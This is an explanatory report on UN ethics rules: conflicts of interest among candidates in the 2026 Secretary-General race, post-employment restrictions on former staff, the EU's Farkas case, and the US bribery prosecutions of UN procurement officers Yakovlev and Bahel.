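The head of her entity would probably refuse, but would probably approve a seat on the board of a publisher of hiking maps, even if it paid a small fee. Many requests are harder to judge. If a bank that finances ships, among other things, wanted her views, the answer would depend on whether it was asking about interest rates or shipping.

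The weak point is that the UN relies on her to ask permission. A P-5 does not automatically file a disclosure statement, so if she accepted the seat without asking, the UN might find out only when a colleague noticed her name on the company's website.

### Candidates from inside the UN

This system depends on a superior who can refuse permission, so it works poorly for an executive head, and worse when the outside interest is a campaign for a higher post. In the 2026 race to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General, two candidates headed UN system bodies when their countries nominated them: Rafael Grossi, the Director General of the IAEA, and Rebeca Grynspan, the Secretary-General of UNCTAD. Both were free to campaign, although a P-4 officer in the Secretariat who campaigned for either of them would have broken the staff rules.

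Governments nominate candidates, the Security Council recommends one, and the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General. In the previous race, in 2016, serving officials kept working throughout. A former senior UN official told PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, that some of them did "unseemly lobbying" to raise the profile of their agencies in New York (*Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss*, 2026).

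Candidates did not have to disclose who was funding their campaigns then, either. Danilo Türk told the campaign group 1 for 8 Billion that the Slovenian government was funding him up to €40,000. Such disclosures were rare, according to the group's *A Focus on Financial Disclosures*. In 2023 the General Assembly invited future candidates to disclose their funding, according to the group's *Resolution ushers in significant reforms despite missed opportunities*.

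The General Assembly went further in September 2025. Under paragraph 42 of its *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), each candidate should disclose sources of funding when nominated, and the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council publish the disclosures. Candidates with positions in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest arising from their functions and the accompanying advantages. The two presidents repeated this request in the letter that opened the race on 25 November 2025, which all 15 members of the Security Council had to agree to.

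Argentina nominated Grossi the next day. On 1 December he told PassBlue that the resolution and the letter obliged him only to consider suspending his work. He said he had seriously considered doing so but had to continue because of the nature and responsibilities of his position, and that he had informed the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agency was then monitoring the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces control, and trying to verify what Iran was doing with its uranium. He was still the IAEA's chief on 30 November 2026, according to Goldberg (2026) in *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing*.

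Grynspan stepped aside when Costa Rica nominated her in early March 2026. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she said the guidance came from the member states she wanted to serve and that she took it seriously. In her view, media exposure, official travel or easier access to governments could create a conflict of interest even if no one misused a position. She said UNCTAD had a strong team and could run without her. Her deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno, became acting head.

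She had not resigned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) still described her as on leave on 28 October. Three days earlier, according to a photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026), she spoke at the opening of the World Investment Forum, an UNCTAD conference, in Doha. If the caption is right, she took part in at least one of her agency's events while on leave.

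### What the candidates disclosed

The funding statements were short. PassBlue's *UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) quotes those of Grossi and of Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile.

| Candidate | Position during the campaign | Stated source of campaign money |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Grossi | IAEA Director General, in post | His own funds |
| Rebeca Grynspan | UNCTAD Secretary-General, on leave | Public and private sources |
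| Michelle Bachelet | None in the UN system | Public resources |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | Guyana's ambassador to the UN | Public and personal resources |

Costa Rica did not say which private sources were helping Grynspan, a significant omission because whether there is a conflict of interest depends on who the donor is. Grossi avoided that problem by promising to pay for all campaign activities himself, but he did not say how he would distinguish them from his work. He also did not answer when PassBlue asked how he would keep the funding separate.

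Two trips to Moscow show why it is difficult to separate campaigning from official work. On 13 March 2026 Grossi met Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, with an IAEA team. Grynspan was due to meet Lavrov on 7 April as a candidate. Russia can veto any candidate, so both had a personal reason to make a good impression. Grossi also had official business with Russia, so no one could determine which part of his conversation was campaigning.

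Sources disagree about whether candidates have to update their statements. The former UN official told PassBlue that they do not, so a candidate could report respectable funders when nominated and take money from others the next day. 1 for 8 Billion argues in *New ground rules for UN Secretary General selection* that they do, because the resolution tells the two presidents to update the public list regularly. The wording fits the former official's reading better, since it gives that task to the presidents and asks candidates to disclose only "at the time of the nomination". In August, Rodrigues-Birkett became the first candidate to update her statement. Her campaign confirmed that all its money had come from Guyana's government and her own finances, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett Releases Updated Financial Disclosure*.

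The group argues that candidates should at least meet the disclosure standard for senior UN staff. The campaign statements cover only who pays for the campaign, so they would not reveal that a candidate owned shares in a company with UN contracts.

### The race so far

By 4 December 2026 the Security Council had not agreed on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, and eight candidates remained, according to AP's *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Council had held its tenth straw poll on 30 November. In these informal votes, each member encourages or discourages each candidate, or gives no opinion. To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

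Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported leaked results in which Grynspan led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Rodrigues-Birkett came next with eight votes each, ahead of Grossi.

In the spring, Adam Lupel of the Coalition for the UN We Need, a civil society group, had called Grossi's decision to stay in his post a strategic error. The poll does not show whether Lupel was right, because governments had other reasons to prefer someone else, including the wish for a first woman Secretary-General. Iran had also opposed Grossi since December 2025 for not condemning the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites (Vilches Arguello, 2025, *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy*). Grynspan stepped aside from her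 post and still faced opposition from permanent members.

### Should candidates have to step aside?

One argument for compulsory leave is fairness to the other candidates. Jean Krasno, who chairs a campaign to elect a woman as Secretary-General, told PassBlue that it was unequal for one candidate to travel on UN money while others had to raise their own. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, of the Center for International Law Research and Policy, pointed to Grossi's closed-door meetings with the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, which few agency heads get. Lupel mentioned an IAEA display at UN headquarters with a smiling picture of Grossi.

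The danger to the agency's own work is more serious. The former UN official imagined a new incident at Zaporizhzhia in which Grossi wanted to be firm and the Russians told him to back off, and he knew they could veto his candidacy. An acting head who was not a candidate might find it easier to stand up to them. The official called this concern speculative, and nobody PassBlue quoted showed that Grossi had changed a decision to help his campaign. Sam Daws, who worked in Kofi Annan's office, described Grossi as a neutral and steady international civil servant.

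But a conflict of interest can exist without proof that anyone changed a decision, and Grossi's candidacy gave outsiders a reason to doubt his impartiality. Krasno was troubled that Grossi had said, shortly before the June 2025 attacks on Iran, that the country was not complying with its inspection agreement. Iran objected to what he did not say afterwards. He might well have acted the same way with no campaign in mind, but inspected states cannot know that, and the IAEA needs them to trust its reports.

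The main argument against compulsory leave is that some agencies need their head in a crisis. The former official replied that a well-run agency has qualified deputies, and Grynspan made a similar point about UNCTAD. That reply is more convincing for a short absence than for a long one. If Grossi had gone on leave when Argentina nominated him, the IAEA would have had an acting head for more than a year, during a war over one of its main inspection subjects. An acting head may also have less influence with presidents and foreign ministers, although that is hard to test.

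Leave would also affect candidates unevenly, because the General Assembly addressed its request only to people with positions in the UN system. As Guyana's ambassador, Rodrigues-Birkett could keep meeting the diplomats whose support she needed, and a serving foreign minister could do the same. Grossi's critics are right that his office was an advantage, but some of his rivals had advantages too. The concern about an agency's independence, however, does not apply to ambassadors, who are supposed to represent their governments.

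Compulsory resignation would go further than leave. It would spare staff the awkwardness of expecting the candidate to return as their boss, but it would deter many capable officials from running. Leave for a limited part of the race, such as the months when the Security Council votes, would be a reasonable compromise. The former official suggested something similar as a tactic, saying Grossi could announce that he would finish some important work and then step aside. 1 for 8 Billion asked for less in its *Principles for Integrity in UN Secretary-General Campaigns*, under which serving officials promise only to keep their campaigns appropriately separate from their duties.

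### Who oversees an executive head

Staff report their conflicts of interest to the head of their entity. Grynspan headed an entity, but the Secretary-General was her superior. The Secretary-General had no authority over Grossi, the Director General of the IAEA, because the IAEA is a separate organization.

It was uncertain whether the General Assembly's request covered Grossi. Daws noted that UN charts list the IAEA as a "related organization", outside the core of the system. He later clarified in a comment under PassBlue's article that the request probably did apply, though some doubt remained. Grossi did not rely on the argument that he was exempt, and the question made little practical difference because he only had to consider the request.

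Under the IAEA's statute, the Director General is subject to the control of the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, so the Board could have pressed Grossi to take leave or could have set conditions on his travel. But the five permanent members of the Security Council, whose support he needed to become Secretary-General, in practice always have seats on the Board. A government that hoped for favours from him would have had little reason to send him on leave.

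The Secretary-General is in an even stronger position, because no official ranks higher and the UN Charter contains no procedure for removing a Secretary-General. The Ethics Office can review the Secretary-General's interests and recommend changes, but it is part of the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General runs. The disciplinary rules are also little help, since the Secretary-General applies them.

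The General Assembly has made a modest start on reviewing leaders who have no superior. Its president, who is not a UN staff member, is supposed to file a financial disclosure statement on taking office and another on leaving. In 2025 the Ethics Office received statements from both the outgoing and incoming presidents. Leave during a campaign would need a firmer basis, because it is a much greater burden on the candidate than filling in a form. Member states could write it into an executive head's contract on appointment, before they know whether that person will run for another post or which of them will support the campaign.

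## Jobs after leaving the organization

UN staff need approval for an outside job only while they work for the UN. Once the P-5 economist leaves UNCTAD, she can join the container-shipping company's advisory board the next day without approval. Many public employers limit such moves through post-employment restrictions, which are rules on what jobs former officials may take or whom they may contact, usually for a fixed period. The UN has some of these restrictions too, but the ones with fixed periods apply only to staff who took part in buying goods and services.

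Even before she leaves the UN, an officer who hopes a supplier will hire her has a reason to judge its bids leniently, and the supplier need not pay her anything until the UN can no longer discipline her. After the move, the supplier has an employee who has seen its rivals' prices and knows which former colleague to contact.

### The 2006 bulletin

Kofi Annan signed the United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), bulletin ST/SGB/2006/15, on 26 December, five days before his term as Secretary-General ended. It took effect on 1 January 2007. His spokesman, Stephane Dujarric, summarized the restrictions as a one-year ban on working for a company the person had dealt with and a two-year ban on contact about old business, according to UN News' *Annan puts in place ‘unprecedented’ employment restrictions for UN procurement staff*.

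The bulletin covers staff who had "personal, significant and substantive involvement" in any of 13 activities, which range from drafting specifications and looking for vendors, through evaluating bids and negotiating and signing the contract, to paying invoices, reviewing the supplier's performance, handling disputes and auditing the whole process. It therefore covers both an engineer who writes the technical description of a generator and the finance officer who certifies the payment. The disclosure programme covers a narrower range of activities. The UN Population Fund's *Post-Employment Restrictions* (2007) follows the bulletin's approach, so the fund's technical managers, who need not file disclosure statements, probably do come under the job restrictions if they draft or review specifications.

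| Rule | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No seeking or accepting a job, fee or other financial benefit from a supplier | One year after leaving | Suppliers the person dealt with in procurement during the last three years of service |
| No contact with UN staff on someone else's behalf | Two years after leaving | Particular procurement matters the person was responsible for during the last three years of service |
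| No soliciting or accepting a promise of a future job | While still in service | Suppliers the person dealt with in procurement during the previous three years |

A serving staff member who receives an offer from such a supplier must immediately report it to the head of office and to the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services, who runs the UN's investigators. The staff member must then withdraw from all dealings with the supplier until the head of office instructs otherwise.

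The bulletin's one-year rule and its rule on job offers to serving procurement staff apply only to suppliers the person has dealt with. Some summaries make them sound broader. Sukayri described the one-year rule as a bar on jobs with any UN contractor, and a United Nations fact sheet tells serving procurement staff not to accept offers from any contractor.

### A job with the truck maker

The United Nations training exercise *Post-employment Restrictions* describes the case of Ms Skalski, a procurement officer in New York who worked closely with the vehicle manufacturer 4X4 while researching the market for trucks. 4X4 won the contract and offered her a job because her negotiating skills had impressed the company. She is thinking of leaving the UN for the better pay, and trainees consider whether her plan raises an ethical question.

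It does, because both the market research and the negotiation are on the list of 13 activities. She has to report the offer and stop working on anything that involves 4X4, and she must not accept the offer, even if the job would start years later.

If she leaves the UN on 1 March 2027, she may not work for 4X4 or take a consultancy fee from it until 1 March 2028. Strictly, she may not even apply there before that date, so her wait would probably be longer than a year. Until 1 March 2029, she may not contact the UN about the truck contract on behalf of 4X4 or anyone else. Between March 2028 and March 2029, she could work for 4X4 and try to sell the UN a new fleet of ambulances, provided that she had not been responsible for that purchase and did not contact the UN about the truck contract.

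The one-year bar also would not stop her from starting at a rival manufacturer on 2 March 2027 if she had never dealt with that company in her last three years of service. The rival might value her knowledge of 4X4's prices more than 4X4 would, but the UN's confidentiality rules continue to bind her after she leaves.

### Who can leave freely

The bulletin does not restrict staff who had no part in procurement, including the UNCTAD economist, whatever their grade. An Under-Secretary-General who spent five years negotiating with a mining company over a peace agreement could join its board as soon as she left the UN, if she had no part in UN purchases from it. A political officer could join the foreign ministry of a government whose elections he had just assessed.

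The rules don't cover consultants either, because the bulletin applies to staff members. Sukayri gives an example from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a specialized agency with its own rules. A former consultant there went to work for one of its vendors and broke no rule, because the staff rules had never applied to him. WIPO also had no contractual clause to stop its staff from joining a competitor.

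Staff of the UN Population Fund moved back and forth between the fund and non-governmental organizations that it paid to carry out its projects. Sukayri counted this as a "revolving door", just like a move to a company. He also described the position of national officers, whom the UN hires in their own country and who may expect to return to that country's civil service. Such an officer may have to refuse a request from the ministry that could be her next employer.

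Some agencies, including the IAEA, have waiting periods of their own.

### The 2026 Standards of Conduct

Paragraph 34 of the International Civil Service Commission's revised Standards of Conduct applies to all international civil servants, not only those involved in procurement. After leaving, they should not take "improper advantage" of their former functions and positions, which includes using or passing on confidential information without permission. The rule has no time limit, so the economist would break it if she gave the shipping company an unpublished UN forecast, whether in her first week or ten years later.

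The paragraph also says that staff who are still looking for a job should not try to influence their organization unduly for the benefit of an outside party in the hope that that party will hire them. It mentions procurement staff and requisitioning officers, who request purchases, and extends the warning to staff who deal officially with member states and other outsiders. Citing Article 100 of the Charter, the Commission adds that governments will refrain from unduly influencing officials who are seeking work with them.

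This wording covers many of the people the bulletin omits, but it is much weaker. It sets no waiting period, does not require anyone to report a job offer, and does not define "improper" or "unduly". If the economist joined the shipping company and relied only on her general expertise, it would be hard to say she had done anything wrong, even though governments might feel uncomfortable about her earlier reports. The provision on governments states only what "is understood" and sets no consequence for a ministry that behaves differently.

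The UN Ethics Office handled nine matters about post-employment restrictions in 2025, or about 1 per cent of its requests for advice, up from five matters in 2024. It had raised the subject in six outreach activities and briefings that year, including seminars for staff about to retire, which may explain part of the increase. The General Assembly had also asked it to keep recommending ways to reduce conflicts of interest, including those arising from the work of former personnel. The count mainly reflects how many people asked for help, because someone who has already taken a forbidden job has little reason to write to the Ethics Office about it.

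### Why a breach has few consequences

Suppose Ms Skalski ignores the bulletin and starts work at 4X4 a month after she leaves. The UN would first have to find out. She no longer files a disclosure statement, and no UN office keeps track of where former staff work. Legal and ethics officials told Sukayri that their organizations had no way to monitor former staff, experts or consultants. The UN would learn of her job only by chance, for example if a former colleague met her at a trade fair and reported it.

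If that happened, the UN could not demote her, dismiss her or take a fine from her salary, because she would no longer be an employee. It also could not withhold her final payments, because it would have paid them before her breach began. Under the United Nations bulletin, the sanction for a former staff member is a formal note in her file with a recommendation against hiring her again, after she has had a chance to comment. This would matter to someone who hoped to return to the UN in a few years, but it would probably not worry someone with a well-paid job at a truck maker.

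National authorities could not do much either, because a prosecutor needs an offence under national law and the bulletin is an internal UN rule. The United States makes it a crime for its own former federal officials to lobby the government in certain ways, but that law does not cover former UN staff. Taking a job with a manufacturer is otherwise legal.

Ms Skalski's functional immunity does not cover her new job, because taking it is not an official act, so a court could hear a claim about it without a waiver. But if 4X4 had promised her the job in exchange for the contract, that could be bribery under national law, and the question of a waiver would arise because she negotiated the contract as a UN official.

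The UN could in theory bring a civil claim against her, but it would have to go to an ordinary court, because the UN Dispute Tribunal hears only cases that current and former staff bring against the organization. The UN would have to show that she had made a binding promise to stay away from 4X4. The legal officers Sukayri consulted believed they had no legal basis for enforcing the restrictions on former employees. In 2017, he concluded from all the statements he had collected that no UN system organization had the legal power to enforce any of its post-employment restrictions.

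### The proposal for contract clauses

Sukayri recommended that executive heads add clauses to the contracts of staff and non-staff by December 2019. The clauses would bind them to the waiting period for their function and clearly define what they could not do during it. Organizations could then rely on these clauses if they took a former official to court. He expected the change to cost nothing.

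UNDP (2018) rejected Sukayri's recommendation in March. In August, the organizations of the UN system replied to him jointly. They partially supported the recommendation, but almost all their comments were objections, and several repeated UNDP's reply nearly word for word.

One of these objections was that it is inappropriate to prohibit people from taking certain jobs when UN salaries and benefits include nothing to compensate for the loss. This is a fair objection to a broad ban, since a specialist in vaccine refrigerators may have only a handful of possible employers and could be left without work for a year. But the 2006 bulletin already makes her wait a year, without compensation, before joining a company she has dealt with, and it leaves her free to join any other. A clause that merely repeated the bulletin would not restrict her further.

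The organizations also worried that a restrictive clause might put off people with scarce skills, whom they increasingly needed for short periods. In the same passage they argued that it made no strategic sense to include a clause they could not enforce. These two arguments do not fit together very well, because a clause that everyone knows to be unenforceable should not deter many candidates, apart from the scrupulous ones who would keep their word anyway. And the restrictions were unenforceable partly because nobody had signed a specific promise.

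Their objection about monitoring was stronger. UNDP wrote that its human resources office lacked the resources to track where former staff and contractors went to work. Even with a perfect clause in Ms Skalski's contract, the UN would have to learn about her new job and decide that a lawsuit was worth the expense.

UNDP also noted that Sukayri had not established how common the problem was. The joint reply added that he had not analyzed whether such clauses worked. Both criticisms are right, but the lack of monitoring makes the first hard to answer, since organizations that do not track where their former staff go cannot know how often those staff break the rules. UNDP was willing to consider clauses for strategically important posts with a proven revolving-door problem.

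The UN Secretariat argued that its letters of appointment already did what Sukayri wanted, because they refer to the Staff Regulations and Rules and the bulletins under them, and so to any post-employment restrictions. It added that repeating one rule in the contract might make staff wonder whether the others mattered less. By 2021, however, its standard offers for procurement posts included a paragraph that specifically mentioned these restrictions, and recruits confirmed by signing that they understood them. This comes close to Sukayri's proposal for the group that the bulletin covers. But the paragraph does not say what the UN could claim from a former staff member who violated the restrictions, and consultants do not receive a letter of appointment.

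Few other organizations seem to have adopted such clauses. Neither the joint reply nor UNDP's reply names an organization that had agreed to add one, and the joint reply said only that the UN system's network of legal advisers would discuss the idea. The revised Standards of Conduct, a natural place to call for such clauses, do not mention them. Outside the UN system, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was planning a different approach in 2017, a confidentiality provision that would extend disciplinary measures to former staff.

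### Rules the organization can apply itself

After an official leaves, the organization still decides whom it hires and buys from, so restrictions that rely on those decisions are easier to enforce.

The UN Population Fund gives its directors of audit and evaluation fixed terms and never employs them again in any capacity, so they cannot soften a report in the hope of a better post there. UNESCO makes national delegates on its governing body wait 24 months before they can join its staff, so that they are not overseeing an organization from which they want a job. The OECD requires a 12-month wait for moves from its governing council to its staff and from its staff to the council. An organization can enforce a rule like UNESCO's just by rejecting an application, without having to search for anyone or go to court.

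UNICEF, the UN children's fund, applies the same idea to its suppliers. According to Sukayri, its supply code of conduct in 2017 made former procurement staff wait two years before joining a UNICEF supplier. UNICEF included this rule in its standard supplier contract, and procurement staff repeated it at every briefing for suppliers, but the employment contract template and human resources manual did not mention it. In a few cases, country offices disqualified companies after discovering that they had hired former staff too soon. Sukayri does not name the companies or explain how UNICEF found out. These are the only cases in his report in which breaching a waiting period had a consequence for anyone.

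UNICEF's current *General Terms and Conditions of Contract (Goods)* (2025) bar a supplier from offering a former official a job, directly or indirectly, for one year after the official leaves. The bar applies if, in their last three years at UNICEF, the official worked on any procurement process in which the supplier took part, whether or not the supplier won. For two years, the former official also may not contact UNICEF on the supplier's behalf about any matter within their old responsibilities, which is broader than the Secretariat's rule on particular procurement matters. The hiring bar is a year shorter than the one Sukayri described, so UNICEF has either shortened it since 2017 or keeps the longer one in another document. The terms have applied to new purchase orders, service contracts and tenders since 10 March 2025, according to UNICEF's *General Terms and Conditions of Contract*.

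The supplier guarantees that it has complied and will continue to comply. If it learns of a breach, it must tell UNICEF. UNICEF may investigate, and the supplier must give it access to staff, documents and premises. If UNICEF becomes aware of a breach, it can immediately suspend or end the contract and all its other contracts with that supplier, and owes no compensation. The obligations continue after the contract expires.

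This addresses several of the difficulties in Ms Skalski's case. UNICEF has a current contract with the supplier, but its contract with the former official has ended. UNICEF can act without going to court, though the supplier may take a dispute to arbitration. The supplier also has far more to lose than the former official. A company that sells UNICEF $20 million of vaccine refrigerators a year would risk all of those sales to hire one person, and it can easily avoid the risk by asking applicants what they did at UNICEF.

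The Secretariat has a similar rule in the 2006 bulletin, under which it can refuse, suspend or end the registration of a vendor that hires someone in breach of the restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Policies and Regulations*, companies that do business with the UN must accept a Supplier Code of Conduct, last revised in September 2024, and are expected under it not to make job offers that breach the restrictions. The United Nations' *Reminder* to suppliers warns that those who ignore the code may lose contracts or the chance to win them. UNDP rejected clauses for its staff but planned to put the UN's restrictions into its new bidding templates in 2018.

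Even with a rule that binds suppliers, UNICEF relies on the company to report itself or on someone else to notice a violation. A losing bidder who recognizes a former UNICEF official working for a competitor does have good reason to complain. UNICEF's hiring rule refers to offers of employment, so it is less clear whether it stops a supplier from paying a former official as a consultant, which the Secretariat's bulletin plainly forbids. Binding suppliers also works only on companies that want to sell to the organization. UNCTAD could not use this method against the shipping company that hired its economist, because it has no contract with that company to cancel.

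### The European Union's power to forbid a job

The European Union (EU) can act against former officials directly. Article 16 of its Staff Regulations applies to all officials, whether or not they handled contracts. Anyone who wants to take up a paid or unpaid occupation within two years of leaving must first notify the institution on a special form. If the new activity is related to the person's work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or approve it with conditions. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, the person may go ahead.

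For 12 months after senior officials leave, the institution should in principle also prohibit them from lobbying its staff for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. Each institution publishes information every year on how it has applied this rule, including a list of the cases it assessed.

Under these rules, an economist who had written about freight rates for the European Commission would have to tell it about the shipping company's offer. The Commission could then make her wait before accepting, or let her accept as long as she did not work on subjects from her old job. If she had worked for UNCTAD instead, it would not have asked her about the offer.

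The EU can also punish people who have left, because its Staff Regulations, which are legislation, make former officials liable to disciplinary action in the same way as serving ones. If a former official already receives a retirement pension, the institution can withhold part of it for a fixed period, though it must leave enough to live on and may not reduce what the person's dependants receive. The UN's 2006 bulletin has nothing comparable. A pension deduction is a serious threat to a retired director who starts lobbying, but a weak one to someone who leaves at 45 and will not draw a pension for many years.

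The EU's system also depends on honesty at first, since the institution learns about a new job from the person who wants it. But under the EU's rules, failing to ask is itself a breach that can be penalized.

### Adam Farkas and the banking lobby

The best-known test of these powers involved Adam Farkas, the executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules and tests whether banks could survive a crisis. In 2019 he asked for permission to become chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks and other financial firms. AFME's members have a direct interest in the EBA's rules.

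The EBA could have forbidden the move but approved it with conditions that temporarily limited Farkas's contacts with the agency and his work on subjects he had handled there. It considered these conditions enough to protect its interests and thought a complete ban would interfere too much with his right to work. Farkas started at AFME on 1 February 2020.

Change Finance, a coalition of civil society groups, complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. In May 2020 she found that the EBA had been wrong to allow the move. She thought the conditions did not match the risk and that the EBA was poorly placed to check whether he kept to them. Even if he stayed away from his former colleagues, he could still tell AFME's staff how best to approach them. She argued that it was hard to imagine a job that would justify a ban if this one did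 not.

She also found that the EBA did not immediately cut off Farkas's access to confidential information after he told it about his plans to leave. Under the UN's bulletin, a procurement officer who has an offer from a supplier must withdraw from dealings with that supplier at once. The UN's rule is arguably stricter on this point, though it covers only a small group.

The EBA's argument about the right to work deserves some weight, because Farkas's expertise was in banking regulation and a two-year ban on every job connected with it would have been severe. But the EBA could have banned him only from leading AFME for a limited time. That would have left most other jobs in his field open to him, such as advising a university or a regulator outside the EU.

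O'Reilly could not reverse the decision, because the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and Farkas kept the job. She asked the EBA to forbid such moves in future where necessary, for instance for two years, and to set out criteria so that candidates for senior posts would know before applying that they might face a ban. She also asked it to withdraw access to confidential information as soon as it learned that someone was leaving for such a job. The EBA accepted the recommendations and changed its procedures, and she closed the case in November 2020.

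She then examined how the European Commission handled similar moves, and finished that inquiry in May 2022. She urged the Commission to approve a job with conditions only if it could credibly monitor and enforce them, and otherwise to forbid the job temporarily. She also suggested approving a job only if the new employer committed to publishing the conditions on its website, where competitors and journalists could compare them with what the former official was doing.

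## Corruption prosecutions of UN procurement officers

An official who takes a supplier's money while helping to choose the winners of contracts commits a crime in most countries, punishable by prison, whereas a former official who joins a supplier too early breaks only an internal rule. Because choosing suppliers was part of the bribed official's job, a prosecutor will normally ask the organization to waive her immunity first. US prosecutors did this with two UN procurement officers in New York, Alexander Yakovlev in 2005 and Sanjaya Bahel in 2006, and convicted both.

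### Alexander Yakovlev

Yakovlev, a Russian, resigned from the UN in June 2005 after allegations that he had helped his son get a job with a company that worked with the organization, according to JURIST's *Former UN officer pleads guilty to taking oil-for-food bribes* (2005). By then, Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, was also investigating him as part of an independent inquiry into the oil-for-food scandal. Investigators found evidence that Yakovlev had taken nearly $1 million from companies that won UN contracts worth $79 million, China Daily (2005) reported.

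The inquiry published its findings on 8 August 2005 and advised the UN to lift Yakovlev's immunity if prosecutors asked. David Kelley, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, asked that day, and Kofi Annan agreed. Yakovlev pleaded guilty the same day to conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering, and faced up to 20 years in prison on each count. According to CBS News' *Guilty Plea In UN Iraq Oil Scandal*, he solicited a bribe under the oil-for-food programme, but the bribes he received came from other UN contracts.

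Vladimir Kuznetsov, a Russian diplomat and the elected chairman of the committee that examines the UN's budget, laundered over $300,000 of this money for Yakovlev between 2000 and June 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FBI arrested him on a Thursday night, and Annan waived his immunity in time for him to appear in court the next day, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Official Charged in Money Laundering* (2005) reported. A jury convicted him in March 2007 after deliberating for less than an hour. He received a sentence of 51 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Judge Sends Former High-Ranking United Nations Official to Prison*.

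The inquiry also accused Benon Sevan, the former head of the oil-for-food programme, of taking bribes, which he denied. It gave the same advice about his immunity as about Yakovlev's. But Sevan had already gone home to Cyprus, and The New York Sun's *First U.N. Aide Pleads Guilty, Scandal Widens* noted at the time that he might escape justice. US prosecutors charged him in 2007 but could not bring him to trial because he was in Cyprus.

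### Sanjaya Bahel

Bahel headed the UN's commodity procurement section from 1998 to 2003. The fullest account of his case is *United States v. Bahel* (2011), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld his conviction. The judges described the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a guilty verdict. Much of that evidence came from Nishan Kohli, a co-conspirator who testified for the government and received five years' probation.

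Around 1999, Nanak Kohli, Nishan's father and an old friend of Bahel's, began to seek UN business with the help of his two sons. He first represented a company called TCIL, and the family later set up its own company, Thunderbird. The trial focused on three contracts.

| Contract | The Kohlis' difficulty | Bahel's help |
|---|---|---|
| Digital radio equipment, 1999 | TCIL's bid failed the technical requirements | Made peacekeeping officials hold tutorials for the company, then objected in writing when they still found the bid deficient |
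| Communications staff, 2000 ($30 million) | TCIL was not paying its workers an allowance, and peacekeeping officials wanted to cancel | Discussed with the Kohlis a plan to have workers sign letters of satisfaction, then helped settle the matter with UN lawyers without mentioning the friendship |
| Engineers for peacekeeping missions, 2002 | Thunderbird was new and had no experience | Told the family about the contract over a month before the UN published it, and read Nishan the final bid figures over the telephone |

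Bahel's colleagues noticed most of the problems with Thunderbird, but their questions went through Bahel, who was advising the company. Peacekeeping officials ranked Thunderbird last of five bidders and questioned its references. Bahel told his subordinates to check the references using only the contact details in Thunderbird's own papers, and he warned the Kohlis to expect a call. When a subordinate wanted three years of audited accounts, Bahel asked the company for only one. When the UN demanded an extra $1 million guarantee, he told Nishan that $750,000 would probably be enough and that he should start by offering $500,000.

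In return, the family paid him $3,000 to $5,000 in cash almost every month between 2001 and 2004, and gave him a laptop, first-class flights to India and seats at the US Open tennis tournament. From October 2003 they rented him a three-bedroom flat near UN headquarters for $5,000 a month, with three months free each year. The previous tenant had paid $8,600 a month, so the discount was worth about $58,000 a year. In May 2005 they sold him the flat for $1.2 million, about $600,000 below market value. Courthouse News reported that the contracts he had steered to the companies were worth $50 million.

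The UN's current financial disclosure rules took effect a year after the sale. They probably would not have exposed Bahel, who lied to the building's board about the rent and the price.

Nishan Kohli received a subpoena in late 2005, so federal investigators were evidently looking at the Kohlis before the UN had a case against Bahel. Bahel suggested that Nishan destroy his laptop. In July 2006 the UN's Procurement Fraud Task Force, a team of internal investigators, reported on the financial relationship between Bahel and the Kohlis, and the UN passed the report to the prosecutors. A grand jury indicted Bahel in secret on 6 October. On 31 October the prosecutors asked the UN to waive his immunity, and it did so the next day.

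After a three-week trial in 2007, the jury convicted him on all six counts. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to pay $932,165 in restitution and forfeit the flat. The restitution, which included salary the UN had paid him while he was suspended, was nearly half the total that the UN classed as recoverable from all its misconduct cases from 2014 to 2024.

At Bahel's trial, prosecutors used the UN's ethics rules to show what he owed his employer. The rules required him to be impartial, get approval for gifts and disclose conflicts of interest. Breaking them would not have been enough by itself to convict him of fraud. In 2010 the US Supreme Court limited honest-services fraud, in which an employee deprives an employer of honest service, to bribes and kickbacks, so an undisclosed conflict of interest no longer counts. The ruling did not help Bahel, because the judge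 had instructed his jury on bribery.

Another charge relied on a US statute that covers bribery in organizations receiving more than $10,000 a year in federal benefits. The Second Circuit ruled that the US contribution to the UN counts as such a benefit. Prosecutors in other countries may have no comparable law, and would need another basis for treating a UN employee's bribe as a crime against an employer their law protects.

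### Bahel's immunity argument

Bahel first claimed immunity after he had lost the trial. In a letter, the UN had waived his immunity for crimes "from in or about May 2003 through in or about May 2005". That period covered the flat, but the contracts were from earlier years. Bahel argued that a waiver had to be express and that the UN had not given one for those years. Vitaly Vanshelboim, a former deputy head of the UN Office for Project Services, has since relied on immunity as well.

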